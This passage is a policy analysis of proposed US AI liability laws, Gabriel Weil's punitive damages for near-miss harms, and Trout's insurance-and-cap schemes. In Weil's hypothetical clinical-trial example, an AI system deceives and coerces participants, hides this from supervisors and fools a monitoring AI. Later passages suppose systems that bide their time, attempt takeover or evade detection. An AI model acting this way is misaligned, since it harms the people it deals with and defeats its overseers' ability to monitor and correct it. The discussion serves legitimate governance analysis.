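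Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, had introduced their bill by 1 October, as Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the main provisions of their AI Agent Accountability Act. An operator would be liable under the federal hacking statute for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face criminal and civil liability for failing to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that it knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

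The bill is fault-based, so a developer with reasonable safeguards would not pay under it, no matter how much damage its agents caused. Hawley's summary of his principle, "if you break it, you pay for it", sounds more like strict liability. Murphy stressed the threat of prison for executives, which might deter a company whose assets could never cover the damage but would not compensate victims. The bill covers only hacking, so it fits the Hugging Face breach much better than the AI LEAD Act does, but it would not help Sam Nelson's parents. Hawley is a lead sponsor of both bills, so he evidently sees them as complementary.

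Two Democratic proposals followed on 7 October. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released one of them, a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The chatbot bills' no-fault rule omits third parties, so the draft could appeal to catastrophe groups and to the families of shooting victims. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes the draft's aim as helping people harmed by AI to sue for damages.

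Trahan had already worked on catastrophic risk through a different bill. In June she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a broad AI package, and its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act in July. The act would require companies training the most capable models to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. It is with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has so far backed the two ideas in separate bills, one about preventing severe harm and the other about who can sue.

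Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, combined more of them in a six-part framework. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and would require independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. It also calls for human oversight of AI-influenced decisions about jobs, health care and credit, a long-standing concern of ethics groups. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* adds that Cantwell proposed legal accountability for foreseeable harms. This is the broadest of the autumn proposals, but it is an outline without statutory text. A foreseeability standard would also leave victims dependent on courts, which have wide discretion over what counts as foreseeable.

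Senate leaders have discussed a catastrophe rule that involves no private lawsuits. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a "duty of care" for AI developers. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send in government auditors. Unlike the duty of care in tort law, this one would make the company answer to the secretary rather than to the people it injured. The measure would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. A catastrophe group might accept that in exchange for strong federal oversight, but a consumer group would first want to know which state laws it would block. The negotiators had not agreed on a text, and President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules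 for AI.

Democrats then won control of both chambers in the November elections. They are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which cites Reuters. Cantwell could return as chair of the Commerce Committee in January. Hawley or another senator would have to reintroduce the AI LEAD Act and the Hawley–Murphy bill in the new Congress.

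## How would punitive damages make firms pay for catastrophes in advance?

A company worth $10 billion loses no more by causing $1 trillion of damage than by causing $10 billion. Its owners lose their entire stake in both cases, and the victims of the larger disaster recover at most a cent on the dollar.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the company plans an AI system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, so a precaution that removed the risk would be worth up to $100 million to society. But the company can lose only $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. On financial grounds alone, it would refuse to spend $2 million on the precaution.

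Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modelled accidents caused by people whose assets are worth less than the harm they might do. Even under strict liability, such people can take too little care. Shavell (2005) explains that they also engage in the dangerous activity too often, because the liability they expect is smaller than the harm they expect to cause. An AI developer in that position would release systems it would hold back if it bore the whole risk. The 2005 model concerns individuals, though Shavell thinks many of its conclusions should carry over to firms.

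Insurance raises the amount a firm can pay, but not by enough. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Weil says that current policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so $10 billion would cover about 1,000 deaths. No insurer could cover a disaster that destroyed the courts or left nobody alive to sue. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible, according to the abstract of his *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. If he is right, ordinary damages do not address most of the risk.

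### Charging for the near miss

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe, while the company can still pay. The process would start when an AI system injures people and its developer can afford to compensate them. The injured people would sue and show that the system failed in a way that could easily have ended in a catastrophe. The jury would estimate how likely that catastrophe was and how much damage it would have done, and multiply the two. The court would add the result to the ordinary compensation as punitive damages.

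Weil's example is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system struggles to recruit participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, hides this from its human supervisors and fools a second AI system meant to monitor it. The participants fall ill and sue. Weil argues that the developer presumably thought the system was trustworthy, and could not have been confident that its dishonesty would emerge in such a limited way. A similar system with larger ambitions might have waited until it could do far more damage.

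Suppose 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage from that catastrophe is $2 billion, so each participant receives an equal share, $20 million, in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

The rule is meant to change what developers do before anyone gets hurt. Weil told AXRP that the rule could in principle work without any company paying, if companies expected to pay and took enough care to avoid having to.

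### The multiplier behind the idea

Economists had long argued for larger awards where some wrongdoers never face a successful lawsuit. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, wrote that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Under the usual rule, the violator pays the harm divided by the probability of punishment. In an example from *Deterrence and Damages*, a violator with a 25 percent chance of punishment should pay four times the harm, so that over many violations it pays, on average, for all the harm it does.

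Weil applies this idea to injuries that nobody suffered, whereas in the standard case the extra damages account for injuries that the defendant inflicted on people who did not sue. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that scholars had treated injurers who escape suit and injurers who cannot pay as equivalent, and propose to distinguish them. The distinction matters here because a multiplier works only if the defendants who lose in court can pay it.

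The multiplier also means that Weil's awards might have to be very large. In the first example, the 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster had an expected cost of $100 million. A dangerous system may never cause smaller harm, and if it does, the victims may not trace the injury to the developer or may lose their case. If the developer has only a 1 in 20 chance of having to pay damages, the award must be $2 billion to cost the developer $100 million on average.

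Weil's clinical trial example leaves out this last division. Its punitive damages equal the expected cost of the catastrophe, $2 billion, so the developer would expect to pay that full amount only if a successful lawsuit were certain from the start. If the chance of one were 1 in 20, the developer would expect to pay $100 million, and full deterrence would require an award of $40 billion.

### Weil's formula

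In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages that a single plaintiff should receive:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that would be too large for anyone to compensate, $100 million in the invented example. CP is this plaintiff's compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. CP divided by CT is her share of that total.

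The last fraction concerns elasticity, which measures how far precautions against one harm also reduce another. EP is 1 if measures that halve the plaintiff's expected injury would also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would reduce that risk by only 10 percent. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms. Plaintiffs therefore receive more when precautions against their injuries would also do more to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

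For example, suppose two trial participants each suffer $10 million of damages (the figures are again invented). The AI system deceived the first, and the precautions that would have prevented this have an elasticity of 1. A software fault made it give the second a wrong dose, and the precautions against that have an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6. If these are the only injuries and CT is $20 million, the first participant gets about $83 million in punitive damages and the second about $17 million, which add up to the $100 million.

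The fraction divides the money between plaintiffs but doesn't reduce the total. If both elasticities fell to a hundredth of those values, each participant would receive the same sum as before. Weil intends punitive damages only for injuries correlated with the uninsurable risk, so a court would first have to decide whether the connection was strong enough for any award, and the formula has no threshold for that decision.

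The meaning of CT is also unclear. Weil defines it as the total *expected* compensable harm, but later says that estimating it only requires working out how much harm the system has actually done. Suppose that a case involving $10 million of injuries had a 1 in 20 chance of arising and reaching judgment. The expected compensable harm was $500,000, and with that figure the formula produces a total award of $2 billion, as the multiplier did. If CT is instead the $10 million of harm done, the total is $100 million, and the developer's expected payment beforehand was only $5 million. Only the first reading fits Weil's stated goal that developers should expect to pay for roughly all the harm they expect to cause.

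The elasticity condition limits what the proposal offers to consumer and ethics groups. A safeguard that stopped a chatbot from recommending drug doses to Sam Nelson would probably do little to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon, and better testing of hiring software for bias would do even less. Plaintiffs in those cases would get little or nothing extra. In the podcast episode *Liability for AI Harms*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution says Weil is less concerned with how AI companies serve their own customers than with harm to third parties. The consumer groups' model chatbot bill has nearly the opposite emphasis, because its no-fault rule protects only users.

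### When the award is too large to collect

An award that grows as lawsuits become less likely can itself bankrupt the developer. The table uses invented figures for a company worth $10 billion and a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. It leaves out compensatory damages and legal costs.

| Chance of catastrophe | Chance that a case reaches judgment | Expected harm | Award needed | What the company expects to pay |
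|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | $100 million | $2 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | $100 million | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $100 billion | $10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | $1 billion | $20 billion | $500 million |

The method works fully for the smaller risk if a warning case has at least a 1 in 100 chance of reaching judgment, and for the larger risk if the chance is at least 1 in 10. For a start-up worth $1 billion, those chances would have to be ten times as high. Character Technologies listed assets of at most $100 million in its bankruptcy filing, so the $2 billion award would have had little more effect on it than an award of $100 million.

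Weil told AXRP that if the chance of catastrophe were 50 percent, the award would be too big to collect. His example suggests that awards could become uncollectible at much lower probabilities. It involves a system with a 1 in 1 million chance of causing human extinction. If 8 billion lives are valued at $10 million each and future generations are given no value, a millionth of the loss is $80 billion. That is eight times what he thinks the largest insurance policies cover, though a few of the richest technology companies could perhaps pay it. Dividing by the chance of a lawsuit would make the award larger still.

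He would have courts decide from the evidence where uninsurable risk begins. A court would start from a low threshold, but a developer that showed it had a $100 billion policy would owe punitive damages only for risks of harm above $100 billion. He would also make developers buy insurance.

A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI developers cover damages that a rival could not pay. Each would contribute in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula might approximate from its computing power and AI revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation already charges banks in a similar way. Sharing the damages would help if they somewhat exceeded one company's means, but AI companies together could not pay for a disaster that destroyed the economy.

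### Dropping malice and recklessness

Under current law, a plaintiff must usually prove malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, and few of Weil's cases would qualify. A developer might test its system thoroughly, follow industry best practice and still run a small risk of an enormous disaster.

Weil would drop the requirement because he thinks punitive damages exist mainly to make up for compensation that deters too little. Compensation deters too little whenever a company avoids paying for part of the harm it risks, whatever its state of mind. Calandrillo (2012) made the same argument about tort law generally. He saw no economic reason to require reprehensible or intentional conduct, and he also criticised enormous awards imposed only because the defendant's behaviour was morally offensive.

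Many lawyers think punitive damages should express society's disapproval, a view that makes the requirement much easier to defend. Weil concedes that extra punishment for a company that was not even negligent "doesn't sit right with some people". Polinsky and Shavell made their argument in 1998, and courts have not adopted it. Weil thinks plaintiffs should keep making the case, but he doesn't expect courts to follow him either.

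That leaves state legislatures, which could abolish the malice or recklessness requirement for AI cases alone or for every tort. The statute would also have to instruct juries to count a disaster that did not happen when setting punitive damages. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that this use of punitive damages is unprecedented and would require a major change of doctrine across all of tort law. Weil agrees that the change is large but replies that it would probably have little effect outside AI, because regulation has largely displaced tort suits in other fields with catastrophic risks, such as nuclear power. An AI-only statute would avoid changing the rest of tort law, though Weil thinks it would be odd to change the rule for one technology.

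A plaintiff can collect punitive damages only if she wins her case, so Weil also wants strict liability for training and deploying systems whose abilities and goals their developers cannot reliably predict or control. Courts could do this without a statute by treating such work as an abnormally dangerous activity. He considers this a much smaller step than the change to punitive damages, but still doesn't expect it to happen by default.

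Weil would also amend wrongful death law. In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, and the estate can sue for what the person suffered beforehand, but neither can recover the value of the life to the person who lost it. Under a literal reading of these rules, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would accept that result, but he would prefer a statute that ruled it out.

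A legislature could also decide who gets the money. Weil suggests that not all of the punitive damages should go to the plaintiff. This seems sensible, since a trial participant with a $100,000 injury has no obvious claim to $20 million that is based on the danger to everyone else.

Courts can announce a rule only by deciding cases, and the first serious AI injury might come too shortly before the decisions Weil wants to influence for a court to rule in time. With a statute, developers would know what to expect in advance. But Weil acknowledges that legislatures almost never make suing easier, and says many of the state legislators he has talked to are afraid of crossing the technology lobby. He is more hopeful about a time when politicians are considering a ban or pause on AI development, because making companies pay would then look moderate.

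### Three Supreme Court cases

Even a statute would have to satisfy the Constitution's Due Process Clause, which the Supreme Court applies to punitive awards. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), BMW had sold a repainted car as new. The buyer's loss was $4,000 and the punitive damages were $2 million. The Court struck the award down and told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how the punitive damages compared with the harm and with civil penalties for similar misconduct.

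Weil's awards would do badly on reprehensibility because he wants them to apply to companies that took reasonable care. A legislature could improve their chances on the last point by setting a heavy civil penalty for exposing the public to a catastrophic risk.

The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. Klass explains in *Punitive Damages and Valuing Harm* that the decision created a presumption that only single-digit ratios satisfy due process. The ratio in Weil's clinical trial is 200 to 1. At 9 to 1, the 100 participants could receive $90 million between them, less than 5 percent of the $2 billion Weil wants the developer to pay.

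An exception covers misconduct that causes only a small loss or a harm that is hard to value, but it may not help much. The participants' own injuries are fairly large and courts know how to value them. Only the danger to everyone else is hard to value. Klass also finds that lower courts often stick mechanically to single-digit ratios even where the exception for hard-to-value harm should apply.

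*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is probably the most damaging of the three. A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may consider harm to other people when judging how reprehensible the defendant's conduct was, but may not use punitive damages to punish the defendant directly for that harm. It added that any potential harm reflected in an award must be potential harm to the plaintiff. Nearly all of N is potential harm to other people. Even if the catastrophe would certainly have killed a trial participant, her share of the risk would be 0.2 percent of $10 million, or $20,000, whereas Weil would give her $20 million.

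Weil argues that the Court's main worry is fair notice, and that a statute would give companies that notice. This answers only part of the objection, because the Court in *Philip Morris* was also concerned that a defendant cannot defend itself against the claims of people who are not parties to the case. That concern seems weaker here, since the size of the catastrophic risk would be a central issue at trial and the developer could call its own experts. But the rule against punishing a defendant for harm to nonparties would still stand, and a state legislature cannot change it.

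A legislature might do better to call the charge a civil penalty and have the state collect it. The rules on punitive damages would then matter less, though the Constitution also limits excessive fines. The result would look much less like tort law, in which the injured person brings the case and receives the money.

### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

Trout expects courts to estimate the link between an injury and a catastrophe ad hoc, with widely varying results that leave out much of the available information. Weil would rely on model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and tends to do. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would use one set of tests to estimate the probability that the system could follow it, and another to estimate the probability that it would if it could. With a 1 in 100 chance that a system could bring down a national power grid, a 1 in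 1,000 chance that it would if it could, and $1 trillion in damage, that route would add $10 million to N (these figures are also invented). The total for the tested routes is a lower bound, since the evaluators may have missed others.

The estimate has to describe the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it when training or deploying the system. The accident suggests that the system was more dangerous than it looked, but also makes a later catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it. Weil says that evaluators should not change their probabilities for either reason. Elsewhere he argues that juries will be better placed than regulators because they have seen how the system failed. He reconciles the two by treating the failure as evidence of what the developer should have known. Jurors who have just heard how an AI system tricked sick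 people may find it hard to use the failure only in that way.

Experts may also disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe. If one puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 1 million and another at 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is either $1 million or $1 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that regulators must also know what to do about the risk. He also thinks jury errors are tolerable as long as they are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

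This last reply assumes that the developer can pay even the highest awards. Suppose the correct award is $8 billion, and juries give $1 billion half the time and $15 billion the other half. The average award is right, but a company worth $10 billion can't pay more than that, so it would pay only $5.5 billion on average. So when awards approach the value of the company, even unbiased errors lead it to take too little care.

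The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler formula, meant to limit the discretion of judges and juries, in a blog post on "foom liability", where "foom" means a very sudden leap in an AI system's abilities. As Weil and Filan describe it on AXRP, the court would go through a checklist of ways in which AI could kill everyone and multiply the punitive damages by a fixed factor for each item that applied. With an illustrative factor of 3, four items would give a multiple of 81. Weil finds the formula arbitrary because it gives every item equal weight. He also doubts that it would limit discretion much, since jurors would still have to decide whether a system that was only partly self-improving counted. He would welcome a formula with inputs that were easier to estimate than his own, which a legislature could write into a statute, but he doesn't think the technical knowledge for that exists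 yet.

Trout also doubts that such awards would give developers clear guidance. A company deciding whether to pay for another safety test cannot know how much the test would reduce a future jury's estimate, and might think its money better spent on lawyers. He would instead make developers pay the government an indemnity fee for each large training run. The government would base the fee on a survey of experts and developers, with payments that reward honest and careful answers. Developers would know the cost in advance and could see from the survey questions which risks they had to reduce.

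Trout seems right that his fee would be easier to plan around. But setting it requires estimating the same unobserved risk before anyone has seen the system fail. Weil makes a similar point about taxing AI systems, adding that if anyone could reliably measure the danger at deployment, a regulator could simply decide whether to allow the system.

### If no warning comes, or developers suppress it

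Trout's remaining objection is that compensable harms correlated with catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Weil replies that the proposal doesn't need many such harms, as long as a dangerous system is very likely to cause one before it causes a catastrophe. He thinks this could happen if a system had narrow goals or a short time horizon and so had no reason to avoid getting caught, or if it tried to seize control and failed.

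Filan suggests that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil accepts that his proposal would not work well in that case and that other policies would be needed. The same problem arises if developers merely believe that warning cases are unlikely, because their behaviour depends on what they expect.

The break-in at Hugging Face looks a lot like one of Weil's near misses, since it could make a jury ask what more capable agents might have done. Yet Hugging Face has apparently not sued, so a near miss doesn't always lead to a lawsuit. Victims would have a much stronger reason to sue if they could win punitive damages many times larger than their loss. If they settled, the settlement would presumably reflect what a jury might have awarded.

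Large awards would also give developers a reason to prevent the warning cases without reducing the risk of catastrophe. A developer might train a system never to deceive patients but leave it just as willing to deceive people elsewhere. Weil says his formula would not reward this, because measures that reduced compensable harm without reducing N would lower the developer's compensatory damages but not its expected punitive damages, unless they eliminated the compensable harm altogether.

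That reply is correct only if CT means expected harm. Suppose the developer cuts the chance of a successful case from 1 in 20 to 1 in 40 and leaves the catastrophic risk at $100 million. If CT is expected harm, the award doubles from $2 billion to $4 billion and the developer still expects to pay $100 million. If CT is the harm actually done, the award stays at $100 million, and the developer's expected punitive payment falls from $5 million to $2.5 million even though a catastrophe is no less likely.

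Neither version deals with a developer that prevents every compensable case but leaves the catastrophic risk in place. Weil lists this among the ways his proposal could fail, though he sees no strong reason to think it likely.

### What advocates are asking legislatures for

When Weil spoke at Harvard in February 2026, his framework still combined strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous abilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Harvard College (2026) adds that he regularly consults with legislators and other policymakers.

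The state bills he has worked on, in Rhode Island and New York, appear to be more modest. The host of The Cognitive Revolution describes them as applying when an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it. The developer would be strictly liable if neither the user nor any intermediary intended the result or could reasonably have anticipated it. This would help plaintiffs win near-miss cases, but as described, the bills would not make the developer pay for the larger risk.

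The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published a model bill in July 2026. The bill's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), does not mention punitive damages. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable once a model had caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or had significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Weil's clinical trial, with 100 injured participants and $10 million of harm, would reach none of these thresholds.

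The summary describes frontier AI as capable of harm too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb, but the bill's strict liability applies only after the harm has happened. That liability would help the victims of a $2 billion disaster if the developer had $2 billion. After a $1 trillion disaster, victims could sue every frontier developer that helped build the model, since the bill makes them jointly liable, and attorneys general could seek civil penalties. But together they could not collect more than those companies own.

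## Can compulsory insurance and liability caps cover what punitive damages cannot?

Punitive damages of the kind Weil wants depend on a warning accident, a lawsuit and a verdict. Under compulsory insurance, developers would pay a premium every year, whether or not anyone had sued them. The usual precedent is nuclear power, since a meltdown could also do more damage than the plant's owner could pay for.

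### The nuclear bargain

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recounts that early in the nuclear age insurers would not cover power plants, and utilities largely refused to build them without affordable cover. Congress resolved this with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The plant's operator alone is liable, whether or not it was careless, so victims do not have to work out which supplier made a faulty valve. The operator must carry insurance, and its liability is capped. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends the same combination for AI.

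Compensation for nuclear accidents comes in layers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the first layer, from private insurers, at about $500 million and the second, from the nuclear industry as a whole, at about $13 billion. The government backs both layers.

Suppose a meltdown caused $20 billion of damage (an invented figure). Insurers would pay the first $500 million. The owners of all the country's reactors would then pay $13 billion through charges due only after an accident. With roughly a hundred reactors, that is about $130 million for each, including those whose owners had nothing to do with the meltdown. The remaining $6.5 billion would fall to the government, and victims would depend on Congress for it. After a $5 billion accident, each reactor's share would be about $45 million and the government would pay nothing.

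Utilities accepted this because it gave them insurance and capped their losses. In return, they gave up the defence that they had been careful and agreed to pay for one another's accidents. Insurers could limit their exposure by forming a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on the compulsory cover. The government has made a modest profit, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, though one bad accident could change that.

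### Trout's version for AI

Trout's liability rule would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", which he defines as events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. A statute could identify them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). The developer of the frontier model would be liable even if it had taken every precaution, but it could still argue that the claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit her own losses.

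The words "easily could have" make this rule broader than the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which applies only after a disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face might well qualify under it, but OpenAI would owe only what Hugging Face had lost, without the extra sum Weil would add for the larger danger.

Making the developer the only defendant goes further than AI Now's objection to developers pushing responsibility onto downstream firms. It would also prevent victims from suing anyone else. Megan Garcia sued Google as well as Character.AI, and Google is now the defendant with money. Trout accepts this drawback because fewer lawsuits and fewer insured defendants would let insurers commit more money to each developer's policy.

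Developers would have to insure against this liability. One of Trout's reasons for this requirement is the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated what it is buying. Similarly, the AI companies that succeed are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. A premium turns a distant and very uncertain loss into a bill that even an over-optimistic company has to pay.

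For disasters that private insurance cannot cover, Trout would rely on his proposed government fee for large training runs. Nuclear operators also paid the government a fee, but it depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower it by taking more care once it had chosen the plant's design.

Trout's survey is meant to make the fee he proposes follow the risk. Experts and developers would each estimate how likely a disaster is and predict the others' estimates. The government would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. For example, if 30 percent of respondents put the risk above 1 in 1,000 and the group had predicted that only 20 percent would, that 30 percent would earn a bonus. People who hold an opinion tend to think it more common than others do, so each respondent should expect her honest answer to be more common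 than the group predicts, provided most others are honest too.

A developer would still want to report a low risk, because it pays the fee. Trout would therefore leave each developer's answers out of its own fee but count them in its rivals' fees. Developers could all save money by agreeing to understate their risks, so he would also fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers.

Trout's sample survey question is how likely a disaster is for a model trained on a given amount of computing power. The answer would be much the same for a careful company and a careless one, which is the flaw he finds in the nuclear fee. Unless the survey also covered each company's precautions, a fee based on the answers would mainly discourage large training runs.

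Some of the money would go to safety research. Developers would choose the projects, and the government would add money to those that several developers funded. Under the usual formula for such schemes, which squares the sum of the square roots of the contributions, four developers giving $1 million each would secure $16 million for a project, $12 million of it from the government. One developer giving $4 million would attract no government money. Money spent on research could not compensate victims, who would have to rely on the government's promise to pay. Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay for an existential disaster either. Against that risk, the fee would work only as a tax that makes developers more careful.

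Weil's insurance requirement rises with a model's dangerous abilities, whereas Trout's fee rises with computing power. Computing power is easier to measure, but a small model unusually good at designing viruses could fall below Trout's threshold, while the developer of a huge, harmless model would have to pay. Weil's rule would cover the small model if evaluators tested it properly. Weil would also prefer the policy to pay only after the developer had used up its own assets, so that the developer has as much as possible at stake. For harm too large to insure, Weil relies on punitive damages, while Trout relies on the cap and the fee.

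### Deterrence above the cap

In practice, a company's liability is already limited to what it owns. Trout argues that a legal cap well above that sum, combined with compulsory insurance, would make the company bear more of the risk than it does now. The table uses the earlier example of a company worth $10 billion with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. It assumes that premiums and fees match the risk exactly, and sets the cap at $200 billion, a figure Trout mentions as a possibility.

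| Arrangement | Damage the developer pays for, directly or through premiums and fees | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Own assets only | $10 billion | $1 million |
| Own assets and $20 billion of insurance | $30 billion | $3 million |
| Own assets and insurance up to a $200 billion cap | $200 billion | $20 million |
| The same, with a government fee for the rest | $1 trillion | $100 million |

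With insurance cover up to the cap, the company would buy the $2 million precaution it refused before. It would still refuse one that cost $50 million, even though removing the risk is worth $100 million to society. It would gain nothing from making the disaster smaller unless the damage fell below $200 billion. For example, a shutdown system that cut the damage from $1 trillion to $300 billion would save the company nothing, although it would save society an expected $70 million.

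Trout thinks little is lost by capping liability, because a higher cap would probably not make developers more careful and would only make them do less. But doing less may be the right response, since his own 2025 study suggests that competition is leading AI companies to deploy products faster and more widely than is good for society.

A more practical problem is that nobody sells $200 billion of cover. Trout estimates that even companies with several very large policies have no more than $20 billion in total, so the second row of the table is roughly the most that commercial insurance could cover alone.

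A shared industry pool could add to private cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a proposal from a group that includes insurers and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. It would combine about $500 million of private cover with an industry pool in the low tens of billions. A hundred nuclear reactors can split $13 billion into fairly small shares, but five AI developers splitting $20 billion would owe $4 billion each. They would owe it just after a disaster that might have frightened investors away from all of them.

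CSIS also points out that a reactor accident happens in one known place, while a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. A statute would therefore have to define what counts as an AI catastrophe. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years disputing whether policies that excluded acts of war covered about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and they settled only in January 2024.

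Financial markets might supply some of the missing money through catastrophe bonds. The developer would pay investors regular interest, and a separate legal entity would hold their capital in safe assets. If a specified AI catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose capital, which would help pay for the damage. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of their licence.

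But AI companies need a bargain less than the utilities did, because they have built their most powerful models with very little insurance, and the utilities would not build without it.

### What insurers cover in 2026

OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to a 2025 Financial Times report that CSIS cites. At $10 million a life, that would pay for 30 deaths. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered using a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Unless the captive buys cover from someone else, it adds nothing to what the company can pay. Anthropic concedes in its share-offering filing that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe at all.

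OpenAI's standard business terms also cap what it owes a corporate customer at the last 12 months of fees. A bystander who signed nothing can still sue OpenAI, but a deployer that has paid her may be unable to recover much of the money from OpenAI.

Deployers may soon have less insurance of their own. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions. Citing The Information, it says state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests. Insurers do not always use the exclusions they get approved, and AIG says it has no current plans to apply its own. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a plaintiff who merely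 mentions AI in her complaint could leave the defendant uninsured against her claim and lose her most likely source of payment.

The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 AI risks with eight common types of business policy in 2025. The policies excluded the risk in 90 of the 112 combinations. That count overstates the gap, since nobody expects a policy for employment disputes to cover a physical injury. Bodily injury from defective AI remained insurable under product liability and general liability policies.

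Even there, cover may depend on how the plaintiff frames her case. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of social media addiction claims, which the plaintiffs had framed as negligent design. The families suing OpenAI also blame the design of its product. If other courts agree with the Delaware judge, blaming the design could help the families win but leave OpenAI uninsured for what it owes them.

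New insurance products are filling a small part of the gap. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when an AI system performs below an agreed level. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million of cover, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. These sums might suit a business whose chatbot misleads customers, but they would hardly matter to the developer of the underlying model.

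Insurers have two main reasons to keep their AI coverage small. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists random losses and a bounded maximum loss among the traditional conditions for insurance, but a flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims in the same week. Insurers also cannot see how their customers use AI, so they cannot easily tell a careful company from a reckless one. Sums already lost or at stake range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada owed over its chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, so an average claim is almost meaningless.

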